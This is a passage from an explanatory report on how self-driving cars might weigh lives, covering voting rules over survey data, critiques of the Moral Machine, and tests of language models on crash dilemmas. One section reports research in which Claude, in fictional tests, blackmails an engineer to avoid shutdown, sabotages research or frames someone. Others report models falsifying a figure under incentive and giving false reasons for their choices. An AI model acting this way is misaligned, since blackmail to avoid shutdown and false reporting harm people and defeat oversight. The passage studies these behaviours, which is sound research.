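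Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. They find that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium, where neither group could gain by changing its answers. If the groups are close in size and strongly opposed, there is no equilibrium, because each group's best answer gives the other a reason to change its own. The car's values could then depend on when the survey closed. With a 30 percent minority, there is no equilibrium from an angle of about 155 degrees, and with a 45 percent minority, from about 125 degrees.

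The researchers argue informally that members of a group would not need to conspire if each knew the size of the groups and the direction of the average. Few survey respondents know this. The Moral Machine's visitors also had little reason to lie, since their clicks controlled no cars. But if a government announced that a survey would set the rules for every car on the road, motoring organisations and cycling campaigns could work out the best answers and send them to their members. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022), which extends the voting-based system, leaves this problem and that of people voting several times for future work.

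Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways to combine weights. One takes the median of each weight instead of the mean, so that a group gains nothing by exaggerating. In their two-group model, however, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other, called random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answers matter only if that person is picked, and then they decide the outcome. A 30 percent minority gets its way 30 percent of the time.

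Economists have objected that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. For cars, a new draw for each crash would give minorities their share of decisions over time, but a single draw for the whole fleet could let one person's opinions govern every car for years. Feffer and colleagues do not recommend either method as a solution. They think people with conflicting values also need ways to discuss and reconcile them, which no formula provides.

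### Arrow's theorem and how the voting-based system avoids it

Some of the trouble affects every voting rule. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever combination of rankings the voters hold.
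- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- There is no voter whose ranking always prevails.

Deciding each pair of options by majority vote breaks the first condition. Suppose a car can take path X, which saves a child, path Y, which saves a doctor, or path Z, which keeps it on course. Three voters give the paths these utilities:

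| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the three voters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. So whichever path the car takes, a majority would have preferred another.

Fioravanti and colleagues explain that the voting-based system avoids such cycles by giving up the first of Arrow's conditions. Its voting rule only has to handle the rankings that the summary model generates. In that model the majority always prefers the path with the higher typical utility, so the majority's preferences follow the order of the utilities and cannot form a cycle. They prove that eight well-known voting rules all pick the same winner from such rankings. A designer could therefore defend a car's decision by citing the merits of all eight rules.

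This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the voters' majority preferences may form a cycle. In the table, each path has an average utility of 2, so the three paths tie in the summary model, and whichever one the car takes, two of the voters would prefer another.

The averaging step also compares the strength of different people's preferences. Rankings don't record strength, so the rules in Arrow's theorem cannot use it. These comparisons help the system avoid majority cycles, but they also allowed one voter to outweigh two in the first example. A designer might accept that if it happened rarely enough. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) likewise treats Arrow's conditions as matters of degree, which is more useful to an engineer than knowing only that some condition must fail.

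### The voting rule inside human feedback

Companies that build language models (AI systems that answer questions in words) combine judgements in a similar way. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, usually fit a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, and train the system to produce answers that score well. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this method treats disagreement as error around a shared opinion. When people really disagree, fitting a single score for everybody is in effect an election. With unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on each answer's score, the scores rank the answers exactly as Borda count would.

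As a result, adding a near copy of one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose three of five people prefer answer A to answer B, and someone then adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. The three now rank the answers A, B, paraphrase, and the other two rank them B, paraphrase, A. Borda count gives A six points and B seven, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace people's individual choices with the majority's choice before training, because they regard the disagreement as noise. This changes the voting rule from Borda count to Copeland's, which counts how many others each option beats by majority. A beats both B and the paraphrase, so A wins. A seemingly routine data-cleaning step therefore decides the result. Neither rule is clearly better. Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable,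 which can be a virtue when people are divided, though critics say it rewards blandness.

A car's planning software also generates many nearly identical paths. If the car applied Borda count to real people's rankings of them, it might swerve left just because the software had generated more paths on that side. Noothigattu and colleagues' summary model avoids this because the losing options don't affect which one wins.

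Two papers from late 2026 study scores that are weighted sums of features, as most formulas for crash dilemmas are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) assumes that a final ranking should agree with unanimous and majority preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that a system can violate such conditions even if every voter's preferences fit a weighted sum. Averaging the voters' weights always respects unanimity, because if every voter gives A the higher utility, so does the average. But it can overrule a majority, as it did with the three voters.

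*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* reports that researchers found a rule in 2024 that keeps the weighted sum and satisfies both conditions, using a version of Copeland's method. The rule can respect majorities only when they are consistent, because no ranking can agree with all of them when they form a cycle. Designers who object to overruling a consistent majority can therefore still use a simple formula.

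### From what people prefer to what a car ought to do

Even a perfect voting rule would only identify what people want. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers often confuse this with what is right. He objects to using crash dilemmas as benchmarks (sets of test cases with a measure of success). A benchmark for recognising photographs works because somebody knows what each photograph shows, but one made from survey answers can only measure how closely a machine agrees with the respondents. Anyone who uses it to measure ethics is treating the respondents' opinions as moral facts.

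LaCroix also thinks this misuses the dilemmas, which philosophers invented to explain people's reactions. On his reading, the trolley problem supports only a conditional conclusion about what explains people's reactions if they react to the cases in a particular way. He holds that dilemmas are designed to have no right answers, and so cannot be used to grade a machine's answers.

That last claim is too strong. Foot thought the tram driver should steer towards the one man, and she offered her distinction between duties partly to justify that verdict. Some of the Moral Machine's questions are also easy, such as whether to spare a child or a cat. But LaCroix's main point does not depend on this claim. Even where a dilemma has a right answer, a majority's choice is not what makes it right, and sparing the cat over the child would be wrong even if most people chose it.

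An argument from "most people prefer this" to "the car ought to do this" therefore needs another premise. Noothigattu and colleagues supply the premise that an approximation society agrees on can stand in for the principles that ethicists have not agreed on. This may be true, but collecting more answers cannot confirm it, because it is a claim about who should decide.

LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts, so social acceptability is the closest a machine can get to ethics. He grants that survey data would then be the right tool. He still objects that researchers often present the data as something more, and that companies could exploit the confusion by calling a car ethical because it did well on a set of dilemmas. For example, the neural network that predicted 77 percent of visitors' decisions on the Moral Machine did not necessarily make the right moral choice 77 percent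 of the time. LaCroix is correct, and researchers can avoid the problem by describing plainly what they measured. But his objection is to mislabelling public preferences, and it doesn't settle whether a car should follow them.

### Leaving the decision to law and owners

In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) argue that there is little need to teach machines ethics, because societies already have two ways of putting values into practice. One is to turn some values into law. Nobody expects drivers to decide for themselves whether it is moral to stop at a stop sign, and a self-driving car can simply obey the law. The other is to leave choices, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker or buy cleaner fuel, to individuals, and the car can follow its owner's wishes.

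Since most people never change a default setting, the authors propose an "ethics bot", a program that would infer an owner's values from records of their behavior. If someone buys recycled paper and donates to an environmental group, the program would set the car to use cleaner fuel and switch off its engine at stops. They regard a thermostat that learns a household's preferred temperature as a simple existing version.

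One objection is that a program like this might learn to speed past a school because its owner does. Etzioni and Etzioni answer that speeding is illegal, and that the law leaves to individuals only the choices that society has judged not to be significantly harmful. This answer works well for fuel and air conditioning, but less well for their own example of a mixed decision, in which the law requires a car to yield to pedestrians and the owner's values determine how much extra room it gives them. A pedestrian's safety would then depend partly on how considerate each passing car's owner was.

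The law may also be silent on a question because legislators have never considered it. No human driver can calculate how to divide a small risk between a cyclist and a passenger, so legislators had no reason to write rules for it. Those who now want to fill this gap need some idea of what people would accept. Surveys of moral judgements are one way to find out, so relying on the law does not make them unnecessary.

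Etzioni and Etzioni would resist basing such laws on crash dilemmas, which they call extreme outliers. They compare the dilemmas to the story of a captured terrorist who knows where a bomb is hidden, which people have used to justify torture. They also cite the legal saying that hard cases make bad law. This is a good reason not to design ordinary driving around crash dilemmas, but a weaker objection to the voting-based system, which is meant only as a last resort.

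Etzioni and Etzioni would have the car choose at random whom to harm in cases that neither the law nor the owner's values cover, with insurance that compensates the victims regardless of fault. If such a case kept recurring, people would update the rules. Random choice is attractive when one life is at stake on each side. When it is five lives against one, a car that chooses at random will kill three people on average, while a car that always spares the larger group will kill one. Hardly anyone in the surveys would accept two more deaths on average to avoid deciding whom to spare.

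### Filtering out prejudice

A different response is to remove objectionable judgements from the public's before combining the rest. The Moral Machine's visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people, and many people would consider a car that did the same unjust. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help to determine who lives, even though their system uses both. They hope that designers will gradually add ethical and legal principles to the system and use the vote only for cases that those principles don't settle.

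The simplest filter sets the weight on an unwanted feature to zero. Whether the designer does this before or after combining the voters makes no difference to a plain average, but it matters if each voter's weights are rescaled to length 1. Suppose a voter's weights are 3 for sparing women and 4 for each life saved, which gives them a length of 5. Rescaling these weights and then removing gender leaves a weight of 0.8 on lives. If the designer removes gender first, only the weight on lives remains, and rescaling makes it 1. Filtering first therefore gives people with prejudiced views a full say on everything else, while filtering afterwards reduces their influence on questions where their views may be sound.

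It is harder to say who should decide which preferences are prejudices. If the designer decides, the machine learns only the public preferences that the designer already approves of, and critics can fairly question the purpose of the survey. But respondents can help choose which preferences to filter out. Before asking people to compare patients, Freedman and colleagues asked them which characteristics should affect who gets a kidney. Visitors to the Moral Machine used its sliders to ask for equal treatment of rich and poor, so a filter that removed preferences based on social status would enforce their own standard.

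This justification does not apply to age. Many participants in the experiments on impartial cars still favoured the young when they could choose otherwise, so a filter for age would overrule their considered opinion. Some would call this preference a prejudice, and others would say that a child has lived less and deserves the chance to live longer. A government may still be right to exclude age, but it would need a moral or legal argument for doing so and could not claim to be only cleaning up the public's answers.

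Filters also cannot add the views of people who never took part. LaCroix notes that surveys like the Moral Machine over-represent people in countries with easy internet access. He adds that collecting more data may not help if the answers reflect existing social inequalities.

### Legitimacy, acceptance and advice

The best reply to LaCroix is that public judgements can have authority without being correct. Drivers should obey a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour because an accountable body set it by a recognised procedure and can change it, even though the limit is not a moral truth. People who will share the road with self-driving cars have a similar claim to a say in how those cars distribute risk, even if a philosopher could give better answers.

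The reply supports some form of public decision, but it does not show that the Moral Machine's data amount to one. An election has a defined electorate, a campaign in which people hear opposing arguments, and another election later. The website had none of these, and its visitors did not know that researchers might use their answers to make rules for anyone. A project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food, came closer to a public decision. Noothigattu and colleagues describe its voters as a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and would live with the results. The people affected by a food charity are much easier to identify than those affected by every car in a country.

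van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, discuss this difficulty for autonomous robots in general. When not everyone can take part in choosing a robot's values, somebody has to decide who may choose, and that choice may leave some views out. Values also change over time, and machines may learn them imperfectly. The researchers conclude that no robot's behaviour will ever match human values completely, and that designers should make the remaining risks limited, justified and open to revision. They compare this to a playground, where children will sometimes fall but the builder can make sure that they do not fall far. For cars, this suggests that a way to correct the weights after a bad outcome may matter as much as the method that set them.

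Some defenders of public input argue, on more practical grounds, that people will not buy or tolerate cars whose decisions they find repugnant. Bonnefon and colleagues feared that an unpopular rule would delay safer cars and so lead to more deaths. This is a good reason to find out what people think, but it does not make their preferences right, since people have accepted many unjust arrangements.

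Van Lier and colleagues point out that a robot whose values are very close to ours may still do something we find unacceptable. A car that reproduced the average of the Moral Machine's choices would favour the rich, and most of the Americans Bigman and Gray surveyed said such a car should not be allowed on the road.

The Moral Machine's creators claimed less for their data than critics sometimes suggest. LaCroix reports that Awad described the survey's original purpose as purely descriptive, and the main paper did not recommend that governments simply adopt the results. A government can use such data to inform policy without being bound by it, and has more freedom to depart from a preference that is weak or changes with the question's wording than from one that is strong and stable.

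However, Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan also co-wrote the paper on the voting-based system, which describes its starting point as the realisation that the same data could be used to automate decisions. That system defers to the law, so how far the public's answers would decide the outcome depends on how much the law leaves open.

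## How language models answer the same dilemmas

The preference models described so far learned from survey answers that researchers collected for that purpose. Language models don't need such a survey because they learn moral judgements from their training text and from people's ratings of their answers. Anyone can give a language model a crash dilemma and record its choice.

Researchers first tried to teach morality to text models directly. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a set of moral questions with crowdsourced labels. The Delphi project trained a dedicated model on crowdsourced moral judgements, according to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026). Later researchers mostly put moral questions to general-purpose models, which answer them without special training.

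### Putting the Moral Machine's questions to a model

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Following the Moral Machine's procedure, Takemoto generated 50,000 dilemmas that varied the same nine factors. Each dilemma described two cases in writing, listing who would die and who would survive, and the model had to choose the case that was better for autonomous driving. Cost limited GPT-4 to 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto then calculated nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for each model and compared them with those of the website's visitors.

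GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked a case about 95 percent of the time, and PaLM 2 almost always did. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size, picked one about 80 percent of the time. A larger version almost never did, so Takemoto left it out.

Most of the models spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. Visitors had slightly favoured women and pedestrians, and every model except Llama 2 favoured them much more strongly. PaLM 2 differed most from people and even slightly preferred saving fewer lives. When Takemoto asked why it had saved a smaller group, it often answered "Because this will result in the death of fewer people", which was false. It often gave the same reason for saving less fit people when the two groups were equal in size. Freedman and colleagues wanted machines to justify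 their moral decisions, but a justification like this one does not show how the model reached its choice.

### Distance from the human average

The follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), covered 52 models. The table gives some of the AMCEs for people and for two OpenAI models.

| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
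|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More characters | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over less fit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The researchers measured each model's overall difference from people using Euclidean distance. They squared the difference on each of the nine AMCEs, added up the squares and took the square root. A model that differed from people by 0.6 on one AMCE and matched them on the rest would have a distance of 0.6, as would a model that differed by 0.2 on all nine. GPT-4 came closest to people, at 0.6 to 0.8. The median was 0.9 for commercial models and 1.2 for open ones, which anyone can download. However, open models with more than 10 billion parameters were as close to people as the commercial ones.

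For comparison, a model that chose at random in every dilemma would have nine AMCEs of zero, which would put it at a distance of about 1.1 from people. At least half the open models were therefore further from people than a random chooser would be, and GPT-4o, at 0.9 to 1.0, was only slightly closer.

GPT-4o does not answer at random, so the fault lies partly with the measure, which penalises preferences that are too strong as well as those that are too weak. If 80 percent of people would spare the larger group in any dilemma, the human AMCE is 0.6. A car that always followed the majority would have an AMCE of 1.0, which differs from the human figure by 0.4. A car that matched the human figure exactly would let the larger group die in one dilemma out of five, which few people would want.

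The measure also compares each model, as a single respondent, with an average of millions of people. Takemoto describes the models as more uncompromising than people, but the data show only that they are more uncompromising than this average. A person who saved the larger group every time would look just as extreme beside it.

Some of the visitors' preferences are also poor targets for a model. A model that treated executives and homeless people alike would differ from the human figure for social status by 0.3, even though visitors asked for equal treatment when they set the sliders.

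New versions of a model sometimes reversed the preferences of earlier ones. An early version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians (an AMCE of −0.7), and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). The distance for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. A carmaker that relied on a language model would have to test the model's values again after every update.

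### Larger models and longer reasoning

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern across 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Each answered 10,000 dilemmas, or 5,000 if it reasoned at length before answering. Larger models were closer to the human average, roughly according to the formula

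D ∝ S^−0.10,

where D is the distance and S the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is about 21 percent closer, since 10^−0.10 is about 0.79. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. The formula accounts for half the variation between models, and the sizes of the commercial models are outside estimates because their makers do not publish them.

After controlling for model size, Takemoto found that newer models were no closer to human judgements than older ones. Nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study could have missed a slow improvement. Companies may also not have wanted their models to match human judgements more closely, because training a model not to discriminate by gender or status moves it further from the Moral Machine's average responses.

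Extended reasoning brought models' answers closer to people's, and it helped small models most. By Takemoto's fitted formula, it cuts the distance by about 30 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters and by only 9 percent for one with 100 billion. But a car in an emergency has milliseconds to decide, which rules out both long reasoning and very large models. That leaves small models without extended reasoning, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that small models were generally the furthest from people. The weighted sum that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed takes almost no time to calculate and comes directly from people's answers, so a language model has no obvious advantage over it in a crash.

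### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Takemoto compared every model with a single worldwide average, and acknowledges that it mostly reflects Western visitors. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, compared models with people country by country. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each with its two options in both orders. For each of 19 models, they measured how often its answers favoured humans, women, the young, the fit, people of higher status and the larger group. They then compared the answers in each language with those of Moral Machine visitors from countries where people speak it.

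Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, had an overall distance from people below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2.45. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest because it tended to choose the same way every time, while human choices vary from person to person.

The language of the question affected the answer. In most languages, the closest model, Llama 3.1 70B, always saved humans over animals, but in Georgian and Filipino it gave animals more weight. In Hungarian and Kazakh it showed almost no preference for fit people. Some of these differences may come from the translations, although the researchers had online workers check the translations for 44 of the languages.

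Jin and colleagues also tested whether models match people less well in languages with fewer speakers. For most models they found no significant relationship. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from human preferences was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. This doesn't show that the model adapts to each culture. Countries mostly share the direction of their preferences, so a model could match many of them about equally well without adapting. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* reports an AMCE of 0.374 for saving the larger group in Japan, where that preference was the weakest of any country. A model that gave Japanese users the worldwide average would be off by only about 0.2 on that factor.

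Many of the newer models declined to answer, so Jin and colleagues wrote the beginning of the reply for them, up to the words "it should save". The models had answered readily about humans and pets or about numbers of lives, but had avoided choosing by gender. Most people in Bigman and Gray's survey also refused to choose by gender when the survey let them. When Jin and colleagues altered four models to refuse less often, the models' answers came closer to the Moral Machine's averages. The Moral Machine also forced people to choose, so forcing a model to choose may bring it closer to the answers people give when they have to choose, but further from what they would want a car to do.

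### Agreement and consistency among newer models

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five models available in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Fifteen were trolley problems, including the footbridge case and one about a self-driving car. Each model answered both with and without reasoning first.

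Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. Madur presented ten scenarios in two versions, and the rewording changed the models' verdicts on at most one. When Jin and colleagues reworded dilemmas in five ways for two Llama 3 models, the models gave the same answer to at least four of the five wordings only 76 percent of the time. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but ten scenarios are too few to be sure, and the two studies used different questions.

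On the 21 disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. But Madur had chosen these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, and disagreement selected this way tends to shrink when measured again. Agreement across all 100 scenarios hardly changed, so the models presumably disagreed more on some of the other 79. Reasoning changed the moral theory that a model named as its basis (in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios) more often than it changed the verdict (1 to 9 percent). As with PaLM 2, the stated reason seems only loosely connected to the choice.

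Madur wrote the scenarios and collected no human answers, so the study cannot show whether the models agree with people. Five models trained on much the same text could all make the same mistake.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether language models' moral choices follow a consistent ranking, as a preference model assumes. Each scenario describes a violation of one of seven moral principles in a single sentence, and the language model has to choose between scenarios. A model that judges betrayal worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disobedience, should also judge betrayal worse than disobedience. If it does not, no set of utilities can fit its choices. Of the widely used models tested, only GPT-5.2 came close to a consistent ranking, and its ranking did not hold for every set of scenarios. Takemoto's method could not have revealed this inconsistency,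 because researchers can calculate AMCEs even for a respondent whose choices form a cycle.

### Saying what is right and doing it

Even a perfect match with people's answers would not show that a model can apply a moral principle. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, point out that predicting the spread of judgements in a population is a different task from deriving a judgement from a principle by a valid argument. A model might predict how many people will accept the sacrifice in the switch and footbridge cases but be unable to explain what distinguishes the two. Such a model may misjudge a case that resembles neither.

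A model may also act against its own judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, had Claude and GPT models write scenarios in which breaking a moral rule brings some advantage, and presented each scenario in two ways. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and reports the average emergency wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but the hospital will get a bonus and Dana will keep her job if she reports less than 30. OLMo-3, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When the instructions cast it as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

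Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. The model reasoned in writing before judging but had to act immediately, which may explain part of the gap between its judgements and actions. It cannot explain all of it, because the gap was smaller in matching scenarios that offered no bonus or other incentive.

The gap also depended on the model's training. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each further trained the same base Llama 3.1 model. Meta's version acted against its own judgement, while the test detected no such gap in Ai2's. Reasoning before acting reduced the gap in both models that had one, but it moved them towards whatever rule the scenario stated, even where following the rule would harm someone absent. These were small models choosing from a fixed list of options, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),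 a survey of the field, reports that the gap between judgement and action widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents, even among models that do well on tests of moral judgement. A model's answers to the Moral Machine are therefore weak evidence of how it would drive.

### Whether training on dilemmas changes conduct elsewhere

If a model's answers can differ from its actions, training it to give better answers might not change how it acts. The best evidence on this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes efforts at the AI company Anthropic to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail him. Two other tests gave it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone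 for a crime.

The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it took the harmful action, averaged over the three tests. Data sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Further training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
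| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect, although the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons helped much more. Examples of advice, in which the AI helps a user think through a dilemma but doesn't face one itself, worked as well as 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the tests. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19 percent.

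Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of it, but their experiment does not fully separate the two. To get answers that contained reasons, the researchers instructed the model to be honest, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. Those instructions are directly relevant to blackmail and sabotage, so the better examples may have taught clearer values as well as better reasoning.

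Training on dilemmas close to the tests also made remaining misbehaviour harder to see. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such dilemmas, and its rate of blackmail in tests fell almost to zero. In situations unlike its training, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. The model trained on advice did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

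The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through later training that rewarded the model for good answers.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a similar method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents meant to make it behave better or worse. The harmful documents worsened its behaviour in situations close to their content, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On realistic tests of conversation and autonomous work, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. The companies used different models, documents and later training, and any of these could explain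 why Anthropic's gains lasted and OpenAI's effects did not.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic write that their methods are not enough on their own to align a model, and that they cannot rule out that Claude would still take harmful actions in situations their tests miss.

None of these experiments used crash dilemmas, but they suggest what to expect from training a language model on Moral Machine data. The Moral Machine recorded which group each visitor spared but not why, so its data most resemble the examples that reduced harmful actions only from 22 to 15 percent. Anthropic's results suggest that the reasons Keswani and colleagues wanted to collect would also make better training data. A model trained on those reasons might judge unfamiliar crashes more sensibly, but only tests of its driving could show whether it gives a cyclist more room.

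## What self-driving cars on the road do

Some engineers regard crash dilemmas as a distraction. In August 2026, David Twohig, a car expert who has worked for Waymo, dismissed the trolley problem as a myth. He argued that a self-driving car should, in theory, never be in a position where it cannot prevent an accident (Caradisiac, *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, 2026). If he is right, surveys about whom to spare are of little use to a carmaker.

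### Whether a careful car ever faces a crash dilemma

A driver who has to choose between two victims has usually made a mistake a few seconds earlier, such as going too fast or following too closely. A self-driving car can avoid this by keeping to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see. Suppose its software reacts in half a second and its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. It needs about 20 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 10 metres from 20 mph. If a bend hides everything more than 15 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from 20 mph but not from 30 mph.

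One second of braking slows the same car from 30 mph to about 14 mph, so a car with enough time to compare two victims and steer towards one of them can usually do more good by braking. The Moral Machine rules this out in its example by making the brakes fail.

Crash reports support much of this argument. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that injured someone or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, a vehicle hit a stationary Waymo from another direction. When a Waymo did make a mistake, it was nearly always being too cautious.

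That leaves 18 crashes in which a different path might have changed who got hurt, and in most of these somebody else drove or rode into a moving Waymo. The fleet probably covered more than 100 million miles in those seven months, so there was at most one such crash for every 5.5 million miles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives Waymo's estimate that a person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime. At the same crash rate, a human driver would have at most one such crash in six or seven lifetimes. But Waymo's fleet covered about 50 million miles between the company's last two safety reports, and could have up to nine such crashes over that distance, so its designers cannot ignore them as an ordinary driver can.

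A car that keeps a safe margin can still be hit by others. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and hit the front of a Waymo coming the other way, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* (2026). Two of the Waymo's riders reported injuries. Twohig's claim is therefore too strong if it means that a careful car can prevent every accident, but it is much more plausible if it means that careful cars will hardly ever have to choose between victims.

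Leaving a safety margin also has drawbacks. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that any vehicle on a road has to accept some risk of collision, and that a robot that accepts none will freeze. Waymo's cars sometimes come close to this. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put out the traffic lights across a third of the city. The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before moving. They got through more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash, but the requests came faster than the staff could answer, and cars blocked junctions with their hazard lights on.

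Stopping is the cautious choice for the car, but it can also move the danger to other people. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI recounts that two minutes later an SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

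### How a cost function divides risk

The main reply to the engineers is that every choice of speed, gap and lane position puts some people at more risk and others at less, even if the car never faces a crash dilemma.

Suppose a car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road with a concrete barrier on the far side. Path A stays close to the cyclist, and path B stays close to the barrier. On a scale from 0 to 1, hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.5, and hitting the barrier would cause the passenger a harm of 0.2. Risk is again probability times harm. The probabilities in this example are invented and much higher than real ones.

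| | Chance of hitting cyclist | Cyclist's risk | Chance of hitting barrier | Passenger's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.4% | 0.0020 | 0.1% | 0.0002 |
| Path B | 0.2% | 0.0010 | 0.7% | 0.0014 |

Which path the car takes depends on what its cost function minimises:

| What the car minimises | Path A | Path B | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | A |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | B |
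| Risk to the passenger | 0.0002 | 0.0014 | A |

Minimising total risk and minimising only the passenger's risk both lead to path A here, but for different reasons. If the engineers raise their estimate of the harm to the cyclist from 0.5 to 0.7, total risk becomes 0.0030 on path A and 0.0028 on path B, so a car that minimises total risk switches to path B. A car that minimises only its passenger's risk stays on path A, even if the collision were certain to kill the cyclist.

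A limit on acceptable risk can determine the path before any of these rules applies. If nobody may face a risk above 0.0015, path A is not allowed, because the cyclist's risk is 0.0020. Path B is allowed, although the car will hit something on 0.9 percent of such journeys, compared with 0.5 percent for path A. Comparing the two settings only by number of crashes would favour the one that is worse for cyclists.

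The harm figures matter as much as the rule, because a planner that ignored differences in harm would treat a light collision with a cyclist like one with a lorry. In the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built, harm depends mainly on how much a collision changes a person's speed, which depends on the masses of both parties. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist weighing 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the formula gives a change of about 9.4 metres per second for the cyclist and 0.6 for the car. The researchers used American crash records to convert these changes into probabilities of serious injury, with separate calculations for people inside vehicles and people without that protection.

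### Testing planners that share risk

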